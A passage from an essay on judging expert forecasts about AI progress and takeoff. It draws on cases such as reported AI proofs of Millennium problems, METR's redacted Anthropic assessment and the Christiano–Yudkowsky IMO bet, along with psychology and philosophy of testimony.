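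Mayland named Hassabis's statement as the biggest factor in his forecast. He knew that he could not judge the mathematics, so he found himself forecasting "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not". He still deferred only partly, giving 40% for 2030, compared with the median superforecaster's 20.5%. If Mayland would have given 20.5% without the statement, it multiplied his odds by about 2.6. An update of that size makes sense for someone who thinks Hassabis is 2.6 times as likely to say such a thing if a solution is coming as if it isn't. But Mayland also had other reasons, such as the general pace of AI progress, so the statement probably raised his odds by less than that.

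#### What happened to the prediction

In June 2026, near the end of Hassabis's year and a half, the problem was still open. Howlett (2026), in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, found that some prominent mathematicians thought a solution was close, while others questioned how much AI could help. No solution had appeared by the end of July, but OpenAI announced one on 8 September. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, proved that the equations can break down in three dimensions. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the proof.

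DeepMind had published no solution of its own by then, and outsiders can't tell whether its team was a few months behind OpenAI or stuck.

OpenAI started its attempt on the Millennium problems after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of them had been solved, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. It set its model to work on all six open problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The agents had the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first one started. The rumours may have been an exaggerated version of work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to work on closely related problems for nearly a year. OpenAI acted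 on a claim that came without evidence, but it could test the claim within days by spending millions of dollars on computing, which few listeners can do.

A second problem was solved on 20 November. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic's model Claude had found the proof. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, and the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

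Someone who believed Hassabis in January 2025 would have had a better idea of what AI was about to do in mathematics than someone who believed the Clay Institute's president. AI solved the problem Hassabis apparently had in mind about two months after the latest date he gave, and 15 months after the president had called AI very far from such work. The president had no AI product to sell and presumably knew more about the problems than almost anyone on LEAP's panel. But how soon AI would solve one also depended on what was happening inside AI companies, and having no commercial interest did not help the president know that.

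It is much less clear that Hassabis had private information that justified his date. A different company trained the model that solved Navier–Stokes, and the training began only in late August 2026, so he can't have been reporting on it 20 months earlier. He may have had a good sense of how fast the field was moving, his team may have had promising results that another company overtook, or he may have been lucky. The Riemann proof helps even less to decide among these explanations, because both the company and the problem were different. It does show that AI's success was not limited to one problem that happened to suit it.

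This is also a single case, and people remember it partly because of how it ended. To learn how far to trust such statements in general, someone would have to collect every dated prediction that heads of AI companies made in, say, early 2025, including the forgotten ones, and count how many came true.

#### Why LEAP's question is still open

LEAP counts a problem as solved when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, not when AI finds a proof. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. A panel of specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was important and probably indispensable, which should be easy in these cases.

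Even a proof published in a qualifying outlet in September 2026 couldn't count before September 2028. The answer for 2027 will therefore almost certainly be "no", although AI had solved two of the problems by November 2026. Mayland gave 2% because he had read the rules. The experts' median of 10% was too high for the question as written, though it was probably too low as a forecast of a proof, which is what many of them had in mind.

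The answer for 2030 depends on how fast the Clay Mathematics Institute works. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process "deliberately unhurried". It had awarded one prize before, more than seven years after the proof was published. The same delay would put recognition of the Navier–Stokes proof in late 2033. The experts' 20% for 2030 would then score better than Mayland's 40%, although Mayland had better anticipated what AI could do.

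### A redacted report and a new timeline

METR's assessment of Anthropic is an unusually thorough attempt at outside confirmation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and they saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR estimated that Anthropic's score on a combined index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

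Most readers have to take a large part of the argument on trust. METR says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable motive, particularly if the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, but readers can't check whether it explains every redaction. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

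This does not always happen when outsiders inspect a company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR noted that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

So a reader of the November report relies on METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR doesn't profit from Anthropic's growth and published its disagreement with the company about the early-warning threshold. But METR needs companies to give it access again, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. And the speed-up is still not publicly established, because nobody without access can repeat the most important parts of the analysis.

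People also tend to drop qualifications when they repeat a finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion was about capabilities on well-specified tasks, and METR added that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

#### The AI Futures Project's update

Five days after the report came out, the AI Futures Project published a much shorter timeline for the arrival of a *superhuman AI researcher*. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance before 2029. In November Lifland and colleagues reported that all of them now thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave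 a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest single source.

The group had given no hint of such a change three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. They also complained that METR's time horizon for coding tasks, the public measure on which they had based their model, had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need before a company could do without its human programmers, or whether any length would be enough. As a replacement, the group preferred the speed-up that AI gives programmers at the leading companies, which outsiders learn about mainly from those companies.

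In November they began by working out how much of the faster pace was due to AI. METR had guessed about 80%. If AI supplies 80% of the extra speed, a pace of 1.9 times the old one implies a speed-up from AI alone of

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72,$$

which agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the true pace is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. At 1.24 there would have been little news, since Greenblatt had already expected about that much for 2026.

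They then used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
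| Extend the rise in AI's speed-up per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Davidson, which assumes that AI progress feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would make several rows wrong together. The last row deserves particular caution. The group's model produces many possible histories from different assumptions, and the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of the histories had reached that speed even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions, so the date of February 2027 is based on histories the group had considered very unlikely. When the group also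 required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. The group called its analysis of why the model had failed highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

Davidson also updated strongly towards shorter timelines, provided "we take the METR report at face value". His revision and the AI Futures Project's therefore rest largely on the same redacted evidence.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but later came to doubt what people were inferring from them (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026). One doubt is about what caused the speed-up. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training explained little of it, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely driver. If so, AI's share would be less than 80%, and the 1.7 would be too high. METR says it saw private evidence pointing to AI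 as the main cause, but readers who can't see that evidence can't tell whether it rules out Tadepalli's explanation.

Tadepalli's other objection would apply even if Anthropic published everything. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from other fields before it could outperform experts in them, and collecting that data might take a long time. METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, which has little bearing on that delay. Someone who thought superintelligence was far off because of the delay can therefore accept METR's estimate without changing their mind.

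## What is gained when an expert is made to give reasons

If an expert's reasons aren't confidential, a listener can ask her to explain her forecast. Her reasons can help him even if giving them doesn't make her forecast more accurate, because he can check them and find the one he disagrees with. Explaining a forecast may also improve it, but that is less clear.

### Whether reasons go with accuracy

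In a 2022 study, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues used software to compare the rationales of people in several forecasting tournaments, from casual participants to superforecasters. The best forecasters referred more often to comparable past cases and more often weighed conflicting considerations. A listener can look for both habits in an expert's explanation. But people who think well may also write well, so the comparison doesn't show whether writing a rationale improved anyone's forecast.

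An expert's explanation may also be a poor account of how she reached her number. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published experiments on how well people explain their own judgements. In one, described in *Stranger than Fiction*, people in a supposed consumer survey chose between four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but did not mention its position when they explained their choice. Similarly, an AI researcher who became gloomy because her colleagues were gloomy may sincerely say that a trend in the data persuaded her.

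*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson thought people know what they think, feel and plan better than an observer does, and that their errors mostly concern why. So a listener can usually believe an expert who says her credence is 60%, and still doubt her explanation of how she reached it. Even that explanation may be more accurate than the stocking experiment suggests. In the experiments in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people who chose between things like homes to rent gave more accurate descriptions of how they had decided than observers did. The observers also did fairly well, so some of what people say about themselves may be a guess that anyone could make.

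#### When explaining makes a judgement worse

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Some students first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses, and those who analysed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

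Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people who look for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, and then change their opinion to fit. A student who can say that a jam is lumpy, but not what is good about its taste, may mark it down. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that students who had analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later than students who had not.

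Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine got a similar result in 1999 with forecasts instead of preferences for jam. They asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in a college tournament, and those who analysed their reasons picked fewer winners. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that the effect depends on the task. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how popular an advertisement would be, which repeated Wilson and Schooler's result, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon.

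A takeoff forecast contains judgements of both kinds. An engineer's sense that a training run is about to fail is more like judging the advertisement, and trying to explain it may make it worse. Judging whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research is more like estimating the length of the Amazon, because she can work towards an answer from things she knows. Most of a takeoff forecast is of this second kind. Nobody has had the feedback that would train an intuition about a whole takeoff, so experts have little skill there that explaining could damage.

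#### Groups that exchange their reasons

In a large geopolitical forecasting project, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. They reported that the teams were more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires general-knowledge questions, then had some of them discuss the answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's first guesses.

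These gains come only when other people hear the reasons. A colleague may know a fact the forecaster doesn't, or notice that she has counted something twice. But discussion has limits. The XPT's participants argued for months, and individually they still didn't beat simple trend rules.

### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Ideally, someone would collect many AI forecasts, separate those with reasons from those without, and compare their accuracy. Two researchers once accidentally made a similar comparison.

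Armstrong and Sotala had a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reported in 2012 that experts and non-experts had given similar dates, and concluded that no group of forecasters stood out. This seemed to mean that AI researchers knew no more about timelines than other people did.

Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's published spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. It did have columns for how each person had arrived at a date, such as by a causal model, a comparison with similar cases or a philosophical argument. One of these columns, "expert authority", marked what were roughly unexplained forecasts. 62 predictions had this mark and 33 did not, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts that the 2012 paper had compared.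 Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

In the comparison, predictions based on expert authority gave much the same dates as the others. This doesn't show that reasons make no difference, because the comparison measured dates rather than accuracy, and two groups that give the same dates may be equally right or equally wrong.

Both groups also mixed experts with non-experts. The 62 included experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who had relied on experts. The 33 included experts who had given a model or an argument and most of the non-experts. If giving reasons helped the experts among the 33 and ignorance hurt the non-experts, the two effects could have cancelled out.

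At least five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups because they had made one prediction with reasons and another without. Grace suspects that whether someone mentions their reasons on a given day is fairly random. Kurzweil has an argument about the growth of computing power whether or not he brings it up in an interview. If someone deleted the argument from half of his interviews, the dates he predicted in the two halves would still match, however good or bad the argument was.

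Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The table gives the share of each group that expected AI in 10 to 25 years and the share that expected it to take more than 75.

| Group | 10 to 25 years | More than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

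The groups do differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences may also have little to do with knowledge, because people who think general AI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

Grace could find the mistake only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. Similarly, when an expert gives her reasons, a listener can find out what is wrong with her forecast, even if the reasons don't make it any better.

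### Drawing the reasons out of one researcher

Suppose Ines, an engineer who keeps training runs going at an AI company, "just expects" a fast takeoff. She thinks there is a 70% chance that AI will take a year or less to go from matching human experts to far surpassing them. A listener wants to know why she chose 70%.

He should write down the 70% before he asks her anything. His questions may make her forecast worse, as with the jams, and she may not remember her original number. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* builds on experiments in which people often failed to notice that what they were shown did not match what they had chosen.

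He begins with a *critical decision interview*, the method Klein's team developed from its work with fire commanders and also used to recover the nurses' cues. The interviewer asks about one real event rather than general principles, and goes over it several times, first for the story, then for the order of events, then for what the person noticed and expected at each point, and finally for what they would have thought if some detail had been different. Ines has never seen a takeoff, so he asks when she began to expect one. She remembers a night in March when an AI agent repaired a training run her team had struggled with for nine days. When he asks what happened on other nights, she recalls three when the agent made no progress, which she hadn't thought about since.

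Next he asks her to *break the forecast into parts*. She decides that three things have to happen once AI matches experts. AI must make research at least ten times faster (80%), a shortage of computing power must not cancel the gain (60%), and AI must be able to surpass experts in most fields without waiting for slow experiments in the physical world (70%). Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so together they give

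$$0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.34.$$

That is half of what she said at first, so either the parts or the whole must be wrong, and it may be the parts. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps, since five steps at 80% each come to only 33%, and people tend to forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. Ines forgot this too. Research that goes ten times faster would probably also find ways to save computing power and replace physical experiments, so she raises the second figure to 75% and the third to 80%, which gives 48%. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong reported in 1994 that breaking up an estimate improved it when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but not otherwise. The speed of a takeoff meets at least the second condition.

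The third method is Klein's *premortem*. A team about to carry out a plan imagines that it has already failed, and everyone writes down why. People find it easier to criticise a plan when told that it failed than when they have to suggest that it might. The listener asks Ines to imagine that AI matched experts two years ago and is still only slightly better than they are. She writes that the largest training runs still took three months each, however many ideas the AI had. This makes her less sure about computing power, so she cuts that figure to 65%, and the total falls to 42%. A premortem only produces reasons against a forecast, so he also asks her to imagine that the takeoff lasted just six weeks. She can't think of much that she hasn't already counted.

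He then asks what would change her mind. Armstrong and Sotala recommend turning a vague prediction into one that somebody could check, without making it weaker or stronger. After some thought, Ines says she would go up to 65% if her company's rate of progress doubled by next June without more computing power, and down to 25% if it didn't. To be consistent with her present 42%, she must think the doubling has about a 43% chance.

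Finally he offers her a *bet* on the doubling. She turns down even odds, and also odds of two to one in her favour. She would only take the bet if she could win $75 for every $25 she risked, so she seems to think that the doubling has a chance of about 25%. That implies a credence in a fast takeoff of

$$0.25 \times 65\% + 0.75 \times 25\% = 35\%.$$

Ines agrees that 35% is closer to what she believes. The listener has also learned that her forecast depends heavily on computing power, which she has no special experience with, so he could ask a colleague who decides how the company uses its chips. He can't tell whether 35% is more accurate than 70%. If the night in March taught her something she can't put into words, he may have talked her out of it by questioning her. He should keep both numbers. If he questions many experts this way about things that will soon be settled, he can find out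 whether to use the forecasts they give before questioning or after it.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano argued for hours in an online chat about how an AI takeoff would go. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for about two decades. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful, and he thought world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky thought AI might change the economy little until some system crossed a threshold, after which it would very quickly far surpass humans.

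Yudkowsky wrote that "intuitive generalizations from experience" ruled out Christiano's picture, and that he did not know how to convey them. Christiano thought it was Yudkowsky's picture that conflicted with experience. Neither could convey his intuition to the other, so Christiano asked for predictions.

#### Whether predictions were owed

Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was already claiming credit for predictions. Yudkowsky had said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. Christiano replied that neither had surprised him much, and that nobody could tell who was right about this unless both said in advance what they expected. Otherwise, each would think that whatever happened confirmed his view. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky chose in AI, science or technology. He said that if Yudkowsky's forecasts turned out about as good as his own, he would take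 Yudkowsky's view of takeoff more seriously.

Yudkowsky answered that his view predicted little about the next few years. He thought that most of the future is hard to predict, that trends sometimes continue and sometimes break, and that his confident claims were about what happens after AI passes the threshold. He said that if Christiano found the world more orderly than that, he should publish forecasts and take credit when they came true. Yudkowsky also pointed out that both of them would extend the same trend lines in the short run, so they would rarely disagree about anything that could be settled before the end.

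This is a coherent position. An engineer may know that a dam will burst if the water reaches a certain height and have no opinion about next month's rain. But if a view allows almost anything to happen before a takeoff, what does happen before one gives us little reason to trust it. When Christiano asked whether it would be surprising if AI were a big business in ten years and still not dangerously general, Yudkowsky said it would be only mildly surprising. Christiano was right that someone who takes this position can decline to make predictions, but then shouldn't count AlphaGo as a point in his favour.

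#### The bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which the best school students try to solve six very hard problems. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under contest conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

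Before settling on 8%, Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at under 4%. He had competed in the olympiad in 2008, and his first impression was that an AI gold by then was out of the question. Then he went through past olympiad papers and saw that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough for gold, and that machines might find several common types of problem easy. He doubled his estimate within the same week, without any news about AI. In a long comment on the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he later called his first guess a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. Having to work out his reasons clearly improved his forecast.

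In July 2025 Google DeepMind's model solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded the answers, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI's model solved the same five, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), and neither model solved the hardest problem. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, so Yudkowsky won the bet.

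Christiano's reasons also give a listener more to judge than the number. He expected that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a specialised theorem prover in a year with convenient problems, and he thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. DeepMind's specialised systems came close in 2024 with a silver medal, though they needed days of computation. But the winners in 2025 were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so he was wrong about the kind of system as well as the result. He was right that AI would take longer to solve the hardest problems.

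#### How much trust should move

The result should shift a listener's trust by the ratio of the probabilities the two men gave to what happened:

$$\frac{\text{Yudkowsky's probability}}{\text{Christiano's probability}} = \frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2.$$

A listener who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better picture of AI should now give Yudkowsky's picture a 67% chance of being the better one. A listener who started at 10% should move to 18%. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.84/0.92, and the first listener would have moved only from 50% to 48%. Yudkowsky's picture could gain much more credence than it could lose, because both men thought gold was unlikely.

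A gold medal should less than double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's when judging who is right about takeoff. Christiano first wrote that it should double, but withdrew this after a reader objected that neither man had spent much time on the question and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano also described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in.

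To put a number on this doubt, suppose there is a 10% chance that the gap between 8% and 16% came from the deeper disagreement about AI, and a 90% chance that it was an accident of two quick guesses, in which case both pictures of AI imply about 12%. Then gold had a probability of 12.4% if Yudkowsky's picture is right and 11.6% if Christiano's is. The ratio is 1.07, so a listener who gave Yudkowsky's picture 50% should move to just under 52%. A listener who started at 10% would need four results with a ratio of 2 before favouring it, but 33 with a ratio of 1.07. Christiano had wanted a larger set of bets for this reason, but he and Yudkowsky could not find more disagreements that would be settled in time.

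He did say beforehand how the result would change his own views, which few forecasters do. If AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from about 30% to 50%. Since he gave gold an 8% chance overall, this implies he gave it a 13% chance if a very fast takeoff was coming and 6% if not. So he considered a gold medal stronger evidence about takeoff than it was about whom to trust.

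The best forecast on the page came from a reader, who gave a 30% chance that an AI would win. When somebody asked why, the reader replied that it was "just an intuition" that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, the result favours this reader over Yudkowsky by almost two to one and over Christiano by almost four to one. But many people read the post, and whoever named the highest number was bound to look best if an AI won.

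## When it is reasonable to believe an expert who gives no reasons

Most listeners can't question an expert as thoroughly as Ines's listener did. They hear a number on a podcast or read it in a survey, and have to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers call what people tell one another *testimony*, and they disagree about what a listener needs before she may believe it.

### Whether trust needs a reason

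On one account, usually traced to David Hume, a listener needs her own evidence that the speaker is likely to be right. She might have noticed that this person, or people in general, usually know what they are talking about. On the other, she may believe what she hears unless something counts against it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites the example of Tyler Burge, who held that people are entitled to accept what others present as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

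Supporters of default trust point out that people have checked only a tiny part of what they have learned from others, and that children believe their parents long before they can test what their parents say. Goldman was not sure that this refutes Hume's view. Small children mostly hear adults talk about things the children can also see, such as a cat or a toy under the piano, so they may get good evidence quite early that people know what they are talking about.

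Goldman left the dispute open because what a listener learns about the speaker matters on either view. Suppose your eyes are closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You may well be entitled to believe him, but not after you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Similarly, a listener may trust a man's description of a company's newest model until she learns that he left before the company trained it.

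Trusting experts by default is more reasonable for some of their claims about AI than for their forecasts. When METR says that it saw internal data at Anthropic, readers can reasonably take its word. A takeoff forecast isn't a report of something the expert saw, and listeners already have reasons to doubt it, since nobody has a record of forecasting takeoffs and other experts give very different numbers. A listener can't accept by default both a 50% and a 1% chance of a takeover within three years. Under Hume's account, she needs more justification from the start, and it isn't enough that the expert is honest or that people are usually right about train times. So on either account, she has to find out what makes this expert's forecast likely to be accurate.

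### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice, who can't judge the subject herself, could use to choose between two experts who disagree.

| Evidence | What a novice can get for an unexplained takeoff forecast |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | None, unless the expert answers questions later |
| Agreement from other experts | Plenty, but many of them have influenced one another |
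| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | Plenty, but mostly about skill at AI research |
| The experts' interests and biases | Often public, such as an employer or shares in a company |
| Track records | Some for short-term forecasts, none for takeoffs |

Goldman thought experts' arguments could indirectly help even people who can't follow them. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and he never rebuts hers, a novice can take this as a sign that she knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much poorer sign, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject well. When an expert states only a number, the novice has no performance to judge.

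A credential shows that other experts tested a person's skills and found them competent. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence that its holder can train a model, but weaker evidence that they can forecast an AI takeoff, because no university tests that skill.

Interests are easier to find out about, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The researchers need not have lied, since companies may also choose to fund the more promising drugs. Still, knowing only who funded a study would help a novice interpret its results.

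Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something the novice doesn't. A forecast about AI takeoff will also become easy to check one day, but only after people have stopped needing the forecast.

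#### Counting the experts who agree

Surveys of AI researchers make it tempting to side with the majority, and Goldman showed when that is a mistake. Let *X* mean that one expert believes a claim *H*, and *Y* that another expert believes it too. The strength of their combined evidence is

$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}.$$

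The last fraction measures how much the other expert's agreement adds to the evidence. If he believes whatever she believes, or agrees with her 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, it equals 1 and his agreement adds nothing. But if he examines her reasons, and agrees 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, the fraction is 2 and his agreement doubles the odds that *H* is true.

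In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that opinions that depend on one another do sometimes add weight. If several careful researchers could have followed anyone and all chose the same person, their choice is some evidence that this person is worth following. That would be a reason to trust the leader more, but not to count the followers as separate witnesses.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices can reliably reach a better justified view of disputes between experts. This pessimism seems partly right for takeoff forecasts. A novice can often find enough evidence to rule somebody out, such as a person with a large financial interest and no access to the relevant data, but rarely enough to decide which of several serious researchers to believe.

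### Whether to replace one's own reasons or weigh them

A listener who finds an expert clearly better placed than she is still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in a passage from *Epistemic Authority* (2012) quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them". She adapted this idea, known as *preemption*, from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops at a red light without weighing his hurry against the fine, though he still knows he is in a hurry.

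On this view, a listener who thinks a takeover has a 5% chance should move all the way to 50% if an authority says 50% and she judges, as conscientiously as she can, that she will do better by believing him than by working it out herself. Zagzebski (2017) stresses in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that this kind of self-reflection is central to her theory.

The main argument for preemption comes from Raz. If I know that an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, but I overrule him in some cases, I go on making mistakes at my old rate in those cases. I can only reach his level by always following him. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashed 75% of the time. Rats always chose green and so were right 75% of the time. People tried to match the pattern by guessing green 75% of the time, which makes a person right only about 63% of the time.

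Lackey (2018) answers in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that a person could do as well as the rats without setting aside her own reasons, by giving the authority's opinion so much weight that it always decides what she believes. The person could do even better by following the authority except when she knows he is wrong.

Some arithmetic supports Lackey. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the listener is right 60% of the time and the expert 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the expert is right is

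$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 73\%.$$

So Raz is right that she should always side with the expert. But when they agree, the chance that both are right is 86%. If she replaces her own opinion with his, she will be 80% sure in both cases, which is too confident when they disagree and not confident enough when they agree. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also finds that preemption gives especially problematic results when the listener and the authority already agree.

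Preemption also has trouble with absurd claims. If a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, Zagzebski says, the patient may conclude that the doctor is not an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can notice the absurdity only by weighing the advice against what she already knows about pills. Lackey is more worried about closed communities, where someone who has learned from the group whom to trust may reflect honestly and conclude that its leaders deserve trust. A person whose colleagues all expect a takeoff within a year could easily be in this position.

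Preemption makes most sense for a listener who has reason to distrust her own judgment. An investor with all his savings in AI shares may know that he will find an excuse to dismiss any warning, so he might do better to adopt a careful expert's estimate without questioning it. Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's thesis, in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in limited cases. But a listener must identify an authority before using even this version, and nobody has shown the kind of superiority at forecasting AI takeoffs that Raz's argument assumes.

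#### Experts as advisers

Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else we know, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own specialist. Advisers should be able to answer questions. In one of her examples, a cancer specialist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She is right, but she knows it only because a competent colleague mentioned it in passing, and she hasn't seen the test results. Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis but is not in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't respond if the patient challenged it. The head of an AI company who repeats a date he heard from a research team is in much the same position.

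Other philosophers also count someone as an authority only if they can communicate their reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts this view with one that requires only that an authority be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. The neonatal nurses who sensed infections would have failed the stricter test until researchers helped them explain what they were noticing, but a parent would have been foolish to ignore them. Lackey's standard is a better guide to what experts owe their listeners than to which experts are accurate, and a listener who follows it too closely may end up trusting whoever explains things best.

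A decision that affects other people needs more than private trust. Ward (2016) argues in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* that only a weaker kind of deference than Zagzebski's is appropriate in court, or anywhere else that people can publicly justify relying on experts. A person may plan her own life around Christiano's number because she trusts him, but a minister who wants to halt AI development has to give citizens, many of whom have never heard of Christiano, some reason to rely on that number.

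### More information or better reasoning

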